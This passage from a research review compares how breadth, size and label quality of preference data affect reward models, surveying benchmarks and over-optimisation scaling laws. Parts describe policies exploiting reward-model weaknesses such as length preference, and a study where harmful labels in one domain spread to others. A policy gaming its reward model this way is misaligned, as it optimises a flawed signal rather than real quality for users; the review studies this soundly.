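| Original labels | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by language models and a reward model, without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, and rejected labels reversed | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The first and last rows use largely the same pairs, and so cover much the same topics, but their scores differ by almost 11 points. Better labels must account for most of that difference. The ablations don't test equally careful labels on a single domain, so they can't show how much breadth contributed. SynPref-40M is also large but uneven. Information-seeking and coding prompts make up 73% of it, creative writing 4%, and editing and role play less than half a percent each.

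The annotation method made a large difference. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels raised the average score by 0.4 points. Adding notes on the type of task and the qualities of a good answer increased the gain to 1.1 points, and the full protocol, in which annotators also used search engines and language models to check facts, increased it to 3.2. Liu and colleagues put the cost at between $0.10 and $0.70 a pair. A course team already has a marking guide and people who know the answers, so it can probably afford labels of this standard.

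The team also trained a separate reward model on each of 39 public datasets. A model trained on 300,000 code pairs averaged 65.0 across seven benchmarks, and one trained on 10,000 maths pairs averaged 60.2. A model trained on all the datasets together averaged 68.9, slightly less than the 69.4 from the best single dataset, which was itself a mixture. The code model also beat one trained on 100,000 Chatbot Arena votes about general conversation, which averaged 61.7. The datasets differ in size and labelling method as well as topic, so we can infer little from these scores about the effect of topic alone. But they show that a broad dataset can be worse than a narrow one, even for general use.

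### One website with many topics

The idea of training reward models on forum votes to reduce the need for human labels goes back to *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021). That paper's experiments were limited to about 5,000 human comparisons and to test data like the training data. *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) revisited the idea at a much larger scale. Most of its pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and each consisted of two answers to the same question with different net votes.

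Before the main run, the team trained Qwen2.5-7B on pairs from different forums and from separate parts of StackExchange. The scores below are averages over the team's five groups of benchmarks.

| Training pairs | Average score |
|---|---|
| All of StackExchange | 71.7 |
| Its mathematics site only | 71.6 |
| Its programming site only | 71.9 |
| Everything except those two | 71.8 |
| Quora | 62.8 |
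| Reddit | 62.3 |

Changing the topic within StackExchange moved the average by at most 0.3 points, while changing the forum moved it by about nine points. Oversampling the rarer programming topics made no difference. These results are the best evidence so far that a reward model can learn general preferences from a single subject.

The course team should still be careful about relying on it. StackExchange answers come from many people, so even answers to maths questions differ in correctness, relevance, length, tone and effort. Two answers from the same language model differ much less. The forum samples also had 800,000 pairs each, over a hundred times as many as the course could supply. The maths-only model and the one trained on all of StackExchange both averaged about 62% on the tests with checkable answers, which include one on explicit constraints. Neither score is far above guessing,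 so the tie is weak evidence that topic doesn't matter.

Quora's low score seems to come mostly from its labels. When the team removed the pairs on which an existing 72-billion-parameter reward model disagreed with the votes, the average rose from 62.8 to 72.2. The same filter improved StackExchange by less than a point. However, the filter also reflects preferences that model learned from other data, so the filtered Quora set is no longer a test of Quora alone. The team left its main dataset unfiltered for this reason.

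A preference for harmful answers also transferred between topics in a much smaller experiment. In *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026), a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct preferred the harmful answer to 99% of medical questions after training on 1,000 medical pairs. It also preferred the harmful answer in 86% of pairs from other domains, such as law, careers and home repairs. After training on 1,000 financial pairs, the figure for other domains was 95%. A labelling standard, including any mistakes in it, can evidently spread well beyond its original topic with fewer pairs than the course team has.

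### What 15 million forum pairs taught

In its main run, WorldPM trained base models of 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on 15 million StackExchange pairs and tracked the Bradley–Terry loss on 12 test sets.

The loss fell steadily for all model sizes on adversarial tests, where the worse answer looks good but is off topic, incomplete or contains a planted error. It followed a power law, so each doubling of the data cut it by roughly the same percentage. Results on objective tests, which have checkable answers, depended on model size. The smallest model improved on none of the six tests. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on tests of simple programming and explicit constraints but got worse on some harder ones, and only the largest model improved on all six. On subjective tests, which record the choices of Arena visitors, trained annotators or GPT-4, the loss soon levelled off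 or rose.

The difference probably arises because people with different tastes can still agree that an answer is wrong or irrelevant. Votes about one subject can therefore train a reward model to detect such faults in answers about another, but not to predict how much detail or formatting a different group of people would like.

The team tested this explanation by looking at style. Early in training, the models ranked 82% of pairs correctly when the better answer was longer, but only 57% when it was shorter. With more data, accuracy rose on the pairs where the better answer was shorter and held steady on the others. As the models lost their excessive preference for length, they agreed less with Arena visitors and GPT-4, who tend to favour long, heavily formatted answers. Using a regression to add length and formatting to the scores changed the results considerably on the test sets labelled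 by Arena visitors and GPT-4, but hardly affected results on those labelled by trained annotators. Even with this correction, more forum data didn't improve the subjective results, so style explains only part of the problem.

The length shortcut faded in WorldPM, but in GENIES it persisted even when a tenth of the pairs contradicted it. StackExchange contains many more pairs in which the shorter answer wins, and the WorldPM models were trained on each pair only once, so memorising the exceptions would not have helped them much. A large enough dataset can apparently weaken a shortcut if it includes many counterexamples. The hypothetical course set has none, because its correct answer is always longer.

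#### Benefits for smaller datasets

The forum-trained models were also trained further on ordinary preference data. The table gives the 72-billion-parameter model's accuracy, corrected for style, first without forum training and then with it. The middle column is the average of eight objective tests, and the last column is the result of the one that tests explicit constraints.

| Later training data | Objective tests | Explicit constraints |
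|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, 7,000 pairs | 69.7% → 74.9% | 59.2% → 63.6% |
| UltraFeedback, 100,000 pairs | 72.2% → 75.5% | 60.6% → 64.3% |
| RLHFlow, 800,000 pairs | 78.1% → 79.0% | 64.3% → 65.4% |

Gains were largest with the smallest dataset, which is encouraging for a team with only a few thousand pairs. But the benefits were less general than the averages suggest. Results on safety were mixed, and with HelpSteer2 the 7-billion-parameter model gained only 2.6 points on the objective tests and lost 1.5 points on explicit constraints.

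In the last column, which measures instruction-following, a very large reward model trained on 15 million forum pairs and 800,000 ordinary ones still picked the answer that obeyed the constraints only about two times in three. Neither kind of data was designed to teach this skill, and adding more of either seems an inefficient way to teach it.

### Subsets of one dataset

HelpSteer3-Preference allows a comparison at a size closer to that of the course set. Wang and colleagues at Nvidia trained a separate reward model on each of its four parts, using Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as the base. They tested the models on RM-Bench, which varies the style of right and wrong answers, and JudgeBench, which tests whether a model can identify the correct response to a hard question.

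| Training data | Pairs collected | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 18,638 | 77.1% | 69.7% |
| Science and mathematics | 4,918 | 78.4% | 68.9% |
| Code | 8,857 | 73.5% | 72.0% |
| Multilingual | 8,063 | 82.4% | 69.4% |
| The three English parts | 32,413 | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| All four parts | 40,476 | 78.5% | 68.9% |

A reward model trained on just the science and mathematics pairs, about an eighth of the dataset, did as well on both benchmarks as one trained on all of it. This is somewhat encouraging for a course team, which might also collect about 5,000 pairs from people who know the subject. But the Nvidia pairs came from real users' varied prompts, with responses from many models, and the base model was far larger than most small teams could train.

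The model trained on code scored only 54.8% on JudgeBench's programming questions, compared with 66.7% for the model trained on science and mathematics. Wang and colleagues think the labelling instructions were responsible, because their annotators considered comments and coding style as well as correctness, while JudgeBench's labels depend only on correctness. If so, the mismatch in labelling standards outweighed the benefit of training on code.

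Adding the multilingual pairs to the English ones lowered accuracy on both benchmarks, even though it increased both breadth and volume. Models trained on the two parts treated length differently. When the wrong answer became longer, the English-trained model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%, while the multilingual-trained model's fell from 84.7% to 78.3%. The two parts also differed in their typical prompts and in which companies managed the annotators. A model that gives a single score has to compromise between such standards. Models that write a critique before giving a score handled the combined data better, and on JudgeBench they performed best when trained on all four parts.

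### Prompts, responses and noise

Within a single domain, a team can add variety to its data by writing more prompts or by generating more responses to each. Hou and colleagues compared these options for mathematics, with each solution labelled for correctness. For the same total of 55,000 solutions, for example, they could train on all 11,000 of their questions with five solutions each, or on an eighth of the questions with 40 each. Using more questions consistently worked better, and the advantage was greater when the reward model had to choose among 64 solutions than among four. The course team should therefore collect new questions before generating more answers to old ones.

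*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) tests another source of variety, comparing responses to different prompts instead of to the same one. This improved the reward model substantially, especially when the responses to each prompt were very similar. The course team's answers are probably similar too, since both come from one language model. However, the labels here came from an existing reward model. A human annotator might find it hard to judge whether an explanation of variance is better than an explanation of sampling bias, and harder still to do so consistently.

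*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) was an earlier attempt to measure what makes a preference dataset useful. It used three measures: how much accuracy rises as the dataset grows, how well accuracy holds up when labels are wrong, and how different the two responses in each pair are. It tested HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF and a set of Arena votes on base models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters.

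Larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data, but on RewardBench they often made no difference and sometimes lowered accuracy. In one comparison, 10,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF did better than 140,000 from HH-RLHF. Composition can matter even when volume is fixed. Pukdee and colleagues compared four training sets of equal size and got different accuracies on the same test. Choosing pairs with dissimilar responses mattered less than expected, often helping the smallest model but making little difference to the others.

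Shen and colleagues' results on wrong labels look inconsistent with Skywork's. After they randomly reversed 30% of the labels, the reward models held up surprisingly well, keeping between 79% and 95% of their original accuracy. These percentages somewhat overstate the models' robustness, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. For example, a model whose accuracy drops from 75% to 67.5% keeps 90% of its accuracy but loses nearly a third of its advantage over guessing.

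The two results are compatible if the kind of error matters more than the number of errors. Suppose annotators would choose the better answer 88% of the time. Reversing 30% of labels at random reduces that to 65%, which makes the reward model less confident but still trains it to prefer the better answer. Shen and colleagues observed this loss of confidence. Errors that follow a pattern, such as a preference for longer answers, don't cancel out, and more data can reinforce them. This distinction may also explain why Le and colleagues lost so little by using labels from a weaker model. That model had learned from the same dataset's labels, so it probably made errors without applying a very different standard. The course team can tolerate some careless labels but should worry about any preference that its annotators share but students don't.

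### Dividing a label budget

A team that can collect only a fixed number of labels has to decide how many should come from outside its main domain. The most direct evidence would come from varying the number of domains while keeping the number of labels and the labelling standard fixed. VersaPRM did something similar and found that a mixture of subjects beat an equal amount of maths data, but that result concerns labelled solution steps and doesn't show which proportions work best.

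A simple model can give a rough answer. Suppose the shortfall in accuracy in domain i is c/√nᵢ, where nᵢ is the number of labels there, and that labels in one domain teach the reward model nothing about any other. If uᵢ is the domain's share of use, the average shortfall is

Σ uᵢ × c / √nᵢ

At the best division, moving a label from one domain to another gains nothing. That requires uᵢ / nᵢ^(3/2) to be equal in every domain, so

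nᵢ ∝ uᵢ^(2/3)

A domain used eight times as often should get only four times as many labels, because each extra label in a domain helps less than the one before.

Suppose the team has 10,000 labels, and people use the reward model for the course eight times as often as for each of four other domains. The course then gets 5,000 labels and the others get 1,250 each. The table compares this division with others, assuming that the shortfall is 5 percentage points with 10,000 labels and never exceeds 50 points, which is equivalent to guessing.

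| Labels for the course and for each other domain | Shortfall on the course | Shortfall elsewhere | Average over all use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 and 0 | 5.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 6,667 and 833 (in proportion to use) | 6.1 | 17.3 | 9.9 |
| 5,000 and 1,250 (two-thirds power) | 7.1 | 14.1 | 9.4 |
| 2,000 and 2,000 | 11.2 | 11.2 | 11.2 |

The exact division of labels among domains matters little as long as each domain gets a reasonable number. Leaving four domains with no labels doubles the average shortfall.

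Transfer between domains can reverse this conclusion. Suppose each label counts as a fraction t of a label in every other domain. When t is 0.1, the best number of labels for the course rises from 5,000 to 6,667. When t reaches 0.25, the team should use all 10,000 labels on the course. Each of the other domains then gets the benefit of 2,500 labels, and the average shortfall is 6.7 points, lower than for any division in the table.

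In practice, transfer will vary across domains. If three of the other domains have a t of 0.25 but the fourth, perhaps requests with strict formatting rules, gets no transfer from the rest, the best plan is about 8,500 labels for the course, 1,500 for the fourth domain, and none for the other three, where the course labels already help.

Choosing the mix of text for pretraining a language model is a similar problem. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) looks for the domain proportions that minimise loss on a target mix. Its theory assumes that domains share no rare skills, and its simulations test how well the theory fits when they do.

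The value of t is the main uncertainty, and it varies with the kind of judgement. The WorldPM comparison of topics suggests a value close to one for some general judgements. For a constraint that never varies in the course data, t is zero, and it can be negative where the course labels teach a misleading preference for length. A team could estimate t by labelling a few hundred pairs in each new domain and checking which ones the course-trained model gets wrong. The Skywork retrieval rule also uses the model's mistakes, assigning most of the next round's labels to pairs that resemble them.

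## Benchmark surveys of released reward models

Developers have trained released reward models on 80,000 to 26 million preference pairs, usually from many public sources. Yet these models do only slightly better than guessing on the newest test of whether they can recognise when a response follows its instructions. This suggests that broad training data is not enough to make a reward model recognise instruction-following on almost any topic.

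In *IF-RewardBench*, Wen, Niu and colleagues (2026) collected 842 instructions with an average of more than five constraints each. Some constraints come from earlier turns of a conversation or from the system prompt, where a developer sets standing rules. A single language model wrote all eight responses to each instruction, which limits irrelevant differences in style. Student annotators or checking programs recorded which constraints each response met. One response counts as better than another only if it meets all the constraints the other meets and at least one more.

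The figures below are Kendall correlations, which are 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for random guessing. Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.13 means about 57% of pairs are in the right order.

| Judge | Single turn | Several turns | System prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash, prompted | 0.589 | 0.460 | 0.489 | 0.513 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.410 | 0.456 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 0.153 | 0.205 | 0.039 | 0.133 |
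| AllenAI reward model, Llama 70B | 0.109 | 0.208 | 0.054 | 0.124 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted | 0.098 | 0.127 | −0.062 | 0.054 |
| Qwen2.5-Math reward model, 72B | 0.056 | 0.092 | 0.002 | 0.050 |
| InternLM2 reward model, 20B | 0.061 | 0.052 | 0.007 | 0.040 |

Wen and colleagues conclude that dedicated reward models generalise poorly. The comparison with Gemini doesn't quite establish this, because Gemini is a much stronger language model than any of the reward models' bases. Llama-3.3-70B is a fairer comparison for the AllenAI model, whose base is a slightly older Llama of the same size. The AllenAI model ranks responses better than Llama-3.3-70B does, so preference training probably helped a little, and much of the gap with Gemini comes from the base.

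The table also includes one specialist, the Qwen reward model for mathematics, which did about as well as InternLM2's general reward model. Both results are so close to zero that the tie is hardly evidence in favour of narrow data, but InternLM2's broader training gave it no visible advantage here.

Part of the difficulty is finding the constraints. When the language model GLM-4.6 received a checklist and judged one constraint at a time, its correlation rose from 0.270 to 0.422. People using the same kind of checklist reached 0.755.

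### Precise instructions in RewardBench 2

RewardBench 2 covers more skills, so it can show whether instruction-following lags behind the others. Malik and colleagues took about 70% of its 1,865 prompts from real, previously unreleased chatbot conversations. In five of the six categories, the reward model has to pick the one good response out of four, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time.

For the Precise IF category, the team added a constraint to each of 160 prompts and used small programs to check which responses obeyed it. One prompt asks for the root meaning of "politics", with an emoji at the end of every sentence. The rejected responses explain the word well but break the emoji rule. In the Focus category, the rejected responses answer a slightly different question. When the prompt asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, they discuss its environmental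 effects or its influence on postwar diplomacy.

Both categories test whether a response fits its prompt, but reward models find them very unequal. These are the mid-2025 scores that Liu and colleagues reported:

| Reward model | Safety | Focus | Mathematics | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 8B | 96.7 | 98.4 | 77.6 | 66.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 8B | 94.0 | 96.4 | 77.0 | 49.1 |
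| Skywork-Reward-V2, Llama 3B | 93.1 | 96.0 | 69.4 | 45.6 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 84.4 | 79.4 | 71.6 | 40.0 |
| URM, Llama 8B | 91.8 | 97.6 | 63.9 | 45.0 |
| INF-ORM, Llama 70B | 96.4 | 90.3 | 69.9 | 41.9 |
| QRM, Gemma 27B | 95.8 | 95.4 | 69.9 | 37.2 |

Most earlier open models scored between about 37 and 50 on Precise IF and above 90 on Focus. They nearly always penalize off-topic responses but often fail to penalize responses that break an explicit rule. Ordinary preference data probably contain many pairs in which the more relevant answer is preferred, but few in which the answers differ only in whether they follow a formatting rule.

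With only 160 prompts, each Precise IF score has a margin of error of nearly eight points, so the differences among the earlier models mean little. The lead of the 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 is too large to be noise. Its training data can't fully explain that lead, because all four Skywork models in the table learned from the same curated pairs, and the Qwen model of about the same size finished 17 points behind. An experimental Llama version that also trained on discarded pairs with reversed labels scored only slightly higher, at 67.8.

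### Human votes and checkable answers

An older benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), tests agreement with people separately from correctness. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) built the agreement part from 16,038 votes by Chatbot Arena visitors. The correctness part has 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, with 32 responses to each. Some of these prompts come from IFEval, a set of prompts whose constraints a program can verify.

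The team included a baseline that simply prefers longer answers. On the harder Arena prompts, the baseline agreed with visitors 59.8% of the time, slightly more often than Nvidia's 340-billion-parameter reward model (59.3%). On the checkable prompts, it averaged 46%, against 61% for the Nvidia model. Both parts are necessary because a reward model that relies on length can look respectable if developers test it only on votes.

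In 2024, the reward models ranked between 54% and 64% of the IFEval pairs correctly. The best model overall, Athene-RM-70B, scored 62% on these pairs, 79% on mathematics and 59% on graduate-level science questions, so instruction-following wasn't its weakest skill. Newer models do much better on the checkable part as a whole. The 8-billion-parameter Llama version of Skywork-Reward-V2 averaged 83.4% on it.

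Frick and colleagues also used nine reward models to choose training data for the same chatbot, and had Arena visitors compare the resulting versions in 12,190 votes. A reward model's scores in its weakest categories predicted the visitors' preferences better than its average score did. The team suspects that a policy exploits any domain where the reward model is weak during training. Nine models are too few to be conclusive, but the result is a reason not to judge a narrowly trained reward model by its average, which can hide a category in which it performs poorly.

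### Thirty-one models and one popular test

For some time, developers compared reward models mainly on the first RewardBench. Liu and colleagues compared 31 leading open reward models on that benchmark and on newer benchmarks. As RewardBench scores rose from about 80 to over 90, scores on the newer benchmarks sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same.

Scores on the first RewardBench can be misleading, and the choice of benchmark can reverse a ranking. In one paper's main table, LDL-Reward, with 27 billion parameters, scored 95.0 on the first RewardBench, and the smallest Skywork-Reward-V2 model, with 0.6 billion, scored 85.2. Averaged over the table's other six benchmarks, the smaller model led by 68.6 to 67.0, although it trailed by 11 points on RewardBench 2.

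The Stanford AIMS Lab's *RewardBench* page now lists the benchmark as saturated. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less closely for other developers' models than for their own, and suggest that some developers may have tuned their models to the benchmark.

Liu's team also found that 16 of the top 20 models on the first RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. Later comparisons draw on a similarly small pool. In *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026), four of the five open reward models are built on Llama or Mistral. Thirty-one models therefore provide far fewer than 31 independent tests of whether broad data make a reward model general. If most of them fail at something, the cause could be a shared base model or dataset.

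### One request, four preferences

All these benchmarks treat one response as better for everybody. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adapt when the same request comes with different preferences. Zhou and Li took 1,097 requests from four domains (chat, writing, reasoning and safety) and had language models write four responses to each, varying formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. The models then wrote a new prompt for each response, designed to make that response the best choice. For example, a terse, formal definition of armed robbery is paired with a request for the precise legal meaning, and a long, casual one with a request for an explanation for teenagers at a safety workshop.

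In RMGAP, every response is right for one of four prompts and wrong for the other three, so no shortcut that depends on the response alone can beat guessing. For example, a reward model that always preferred the longest response would get exactly 50% of pairs right and pick the best of four 25% of the time. This makes RMGAP a useful complement to tests that delete the question.

Zhou and Li tested 24 configurations, some of which were the same model with different scoring methods. The best result on pairs was 70.0%, from the Qwen3 8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2. The Llama version scored two points lower, although it had led by 17 points on Precise IF. Following a literal rule and matching a described taste seem to be partly separate skills. The best result when choosing among four responses was 49.3%, from a much larger Qwen model that ranked all the responses at once.

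In this test, reward models that picked the best of four responses 39–45% of the time ranked 63–67% of pairs correctly. Earlier models' Precise IF scores in the 39–45% range are therefore probably less bad than they look, though still poor.

Rewording a prompt often changed how the models ranked the responses. Zhou and Li wrote two paraphrases of each prompt. The Qwen3 8B Skywork model ranked the four responses identically for all three wordings only 58% of the time, and the large Qwen model did so 16% of the time.

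The test is somewhat artificial because language models wrote the responses and the tailored prompts, and real users seldom describe the style they want so fully. Some prompts may also suit two responses about equally well, so a perfect score may be impossible. Some newer reward models, such as *RewardAnything* (2025), take written judging criteria as an input, which may suit this kind of task better.

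### Creative writing

General reward models have particular trouble with fiction and other creative work. The Qwen3 8B Skywork model picked the right response out of four 45.2% of the time on RMGAP's writing prompts, compared with 56.1% on its chat prompts. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model acting as a judge scored 36.9% on writing and 50.0% on chat. But RMGAP tests only whether a response's style suits the request. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) introduced a benchmark aimed more directly at literary taste. It has 1,800 pairs in English and Chinese, from which the team screened out responses with objective faults.

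Reward models judge a field better when they are trained on preferences from that field. In *UniCreative* (2026), a reward model built for creative writing agreed with the benchmark's preferred choices 80.7% of the time, compared with 73.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a general assistant. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) cites an earlier comparison in which trained reward models also beat untrained judges on creative writing.

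One reason may be that people in a field reward qualities they can't fully describe. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) gathered real decisions such as magazine selections, book deals and readers' votes. They compared language models trained on the texts and decisions with models that saw only scores on explicit criteria, including rubrics and small programs. The criteria captured at least 85% of the preference in code, mathematics, journalism and law, but only 61–85% in humour, creative writing and peer review.

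This is an argument for focused data, because even a carefully written general standard of quality can miss part of what a field values. The argument also applies to the course team. Experienced teachers may recognise a good explanation of sampling error without being able to say what makes it good, and their labels could teach a reward model something that no public mixture contains.

### Separating the data from everything else

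Released reward models differ in base model, size, training method and label quality as well as in the breadth of their data. A survey can show that they do badly on explicit constraints, but it can't show that the data is the cause or how a model trained on a narrow dataset would have done under the same conditions.

Malik and colleagues came closer by training their own reward models on two preference mixtures, separately and together. The Tulu mixture has about 270,000 pairs labelled by GPT-4o, and the older Skywork mixture has 80,000 pairs selected from public datasets. The table gives the best run for each mixture and for the two combined.

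| Base model | Training data | Average | Factuality | Focus | Precise IF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Tulu | 69.4 | 75.4 | 76.2 | 45.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Skywork | 70.5 | 62.5 | 92.3 | 38.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Both | 72.8 | 74.3 | 90.7 | 44.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Tulu | 63.7 | 69.1 | 76.0 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Skywork | 64.5 | 60.6 | 83.4 | 31.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Both | 73.3 | 74.7 | 81.4 | 44.4 |

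The two mixtures had different strengths, and combining them gave the best average on every base model where the team tried each mixture alone and both together. On precise instructions, the combination helped Qwen a lot but did not help Llama. Both mixtures are broad, so the experiment does not directly test training on a single domain.

*VERA* (2026) fine-tuned language-model judges on public judgements and Arena votes, with no training aimed at safety. Their accuracy on RewardBench 2's safety questions fell from 81% to 50% for an 8-billion-parameter judge and from 81% to 57% for a 14-billion-parameter one. A course team that fine-tunes an existing reward model on its own pairs also risks weakening abilities that those pairs don't cover. The team could detect the damage by running RewardBench 2 before and after fine-tuning.

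## Training a language model against a narrowly trained reward model

A reward model can do well on a fixed set of test pairs and still give a policy misleading rewards, because training moves the policy towards responses unlike any in the original pairs. Theory gives only an upper limit on the harm from the resulting errors, so several teams have measured the harm by optimising a policy against a reward model and checking its responses with a better judge.

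### Over-optimisation

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human judges with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model, whose scores they treated as true quality. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of responses to varied instructions. They trained smaller reward models on those labels, optimised a policy against each one, and tracked the policy's gold score.

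As the policy raised the smaller model's score, the gold score rose at first and later fell. This is over-optimisation. Write d for the square root of the KL distance between the policy and its starting model. The team found that these curves fit the gold score well:

Gain from best-of-N = d × (α − β × d)

Gain from reinforcement learning = d × (α − β × log d)

α measures how quickly quality improves at first, and β measures how quickly the improvement diminishes. For best-of-N, the KL distance is log N − (N − 1)/N.

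In a hypothetical case where α is 1 and β is 0.2, quality peaks at a gain of 1.25, when the reward model picks the highest-scoring of about 1,400 responses. If a narrower dataset doubled β, quality would peak at half that gain, when the reward model picks from only 12 responses, and its pick from 1,400 would be no better than a response chosen at random.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike the training data. If the longer answer was always better in the training pairs, the reward model may learn to always prefer longer answers, and the policy will keep lengthening its answers after this stops helping. Their prompts were broad, so they didn't measure the effect of a narrow dataset, but it should make unfamiliar responses more common.

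In the same experiments, reward models of every size did little better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. Four passes over the same comparisons gave no better gold score than one, but four times as many comparisons helped substantially. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, and didn't improve the quality reached at a given distance from the starting model. This suggests that the penalty won't make up for missing coverage in the preference data, though the result may depend on the training settings.

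Training directly on preference pairs doesn't avoid the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score. Smaller models relied more on simple features such as length.

### How far more comparisons help

Gao's team found no clean formula for the effect of dataset size. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They prove that even a policy making the best possible use of M comparisons can gain at most

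σ × √(2 × min[K, log(1 + 2pM)])

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses and K is the KL distance the policy may move. The remaining term, p, is the chance that a given response is a candidate answer to the current prompt. Aouad and colleagues describe it as a rough measure of how well preference data carry over between prompts.

Because p and M enter only as a product, dividing p by 100 has the same effect as discarding 99% of the comparisons. With 5,000 comparisons and no limit on K, a policy can gain at most 3.0σ when p is 0.01, but only 1.2σ when p is 0.0001. Raising the limit back to 3.0σ would then take 500,000 comparisons. In the theory, the recommended K is around log(pM), since moving further risks over-optimisation. With 5,000 comparisons, that is roughly best-of-135 when p is 0.01 and no optimisation when p is 0.0001.

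These figures are only a loose guide for the course team. The theory assumes that a label on one response carries no information about similar responses, but real reward models generalise between them. It also assumes the best possible use of the data, so irrelevant comparisons don't help but do no harm. In practice, a reward model can learn a shortcut from those comparisons and make the policy worse.

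The experiments used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The team selected or reweighted existing responses and didn't train a policy. As the number of comparisons, M, rose from 600 to 300,000, the highest gain from best-of-N grew roughly as √log M, so each extra comparison helped less than the one before. For the smallest reward model, this curve explained 99% of the variation, against 57% for a straight line, though a log M curve fitted almost as well. Every prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest a thousand. Some of the gain probably came from the greater variety of prompts, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of more comparisons.

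### Three changes of domain

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, did train policies, using preferences from one domain and testing in another. They studied three pairs of domains:

- summaries of Reddit posts, then summaries of news articles
- questions to a Reddit forum for engineers, then questions to one for cooks
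- prompts about cybercrime, then prompts about violence and physical harm

The experiments started from two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B, and compared five ways of learning from preferences. DPO, KTO and ORPO train the policy directly on labelled responses. PPO and GRPO are reinforcement-learning algorithms that use a separate reward model. GRPO samples several responses to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average.

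In the most useful runs for judging a narrow reward model, the policy first learned to imitate examples from both domains, and the preferences came only from the source domain. Each cell below gives the source result, then the target result. For summaries and questions, the result is how often GPT-5-nano preferred the policy's response to a human-written one. For safety, it is the percentage of responses that OpenAI's moderation tool didn't flag.

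| Task and base model | Before preference training | After PPO | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Llama | 61.6 / 57.3 | 62.5 / 58.1 | 67.9 / 60.7 |
| Summaries, OLMo | 41.5 / 40.4 | 46.3 / 42.9 | 72.5 / 55.9 |
| Questions, Llama | 59.1 / 60.7 | 55.5 / 61.4 | 54.6 / 61.3 |
| Questions, OLMo | 62.3 / 66.2 | 62.9 / 61.7 | 62.6 / 60.2 |
| Safety, Llama | 42.8 / 40.2 | 39.8 / 44.0 | 41.9 / 40.4 |
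| Safety, OLMo | 42.5 / 38.7 | 36.6 / 49.5 | 45.0 / 42.5 |

With both base models, GRPO improved news summaries about half as much as it improved summaries of Reddit posts. A reward model trained only on Reddit preferences was therefore useful for training the policies to summarise news.

Training against the Reddit reward model sometimes improved news summaries even when the policy had seen no news examples. Llama won 36.1% of the news comparisons after learning to imitate only Reddit summaries. Training it against the reward model raised that to 58.8% with GRPO and 59.7% with PPO. But PPO also cut its win rate on Reddit posts from 59.6% to 44.3%, and Karouzos and colleagues suspect that the policy had partly forgotten the Reddit style. The same training raised OLMo's news win rate by only three or four points, to 42.8% with GRPO and 41.7% with PPO.

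This is an easier test than the course team would face. Preference training used Reddit prompts, so only the policy's skill had to transfer to news, and the reward model never had to score a news summary. If the course team trained a general assistant, its reward model would have to score answers about cookery and law throughout training, and the policy could exploit any mistakes.

#### Why the near shift cost little

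On the forum questions, source and target win rates stayed within about eight points of each other. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that general signs of helpfulness transfer from engineering to cooking more easily than a summarising style does from Reddit to news.

Judging from the table, a less encouraging reason may be that training against the engineering reward model hardly improved answers to engineering questions, so there was little improvement to lose when the questions changed to cooking. OLMo's win rate on cooking questions fell by four to six points.

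The judge's scores also failed to reflect some of the harm from narrow training. One user asked why cooks put vegetables under a roasting turkey. The answer from a policy trained on engineers' preferences explained how the vegetables stop fat from smoking and catching fire, while answers from policies whose training included cooking answers focused more on stock, gravy and flavour. When the team instructed the judge to consider whether an answer suited a cooking forum, the win rate of a policy trained with DPO on engineering data alone fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

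The safety results are weak evidence about transfer, because the reward model trained on cybercrime preferences didn't make answers about cybercrime much safer either. The labels record which of two responses was safer, and both may have been unsafe. With better training pairs, GRPO brought Llama's safety scores to 99.8% on cybercrime and 95.6% on violence.

#### Reward models against DPO

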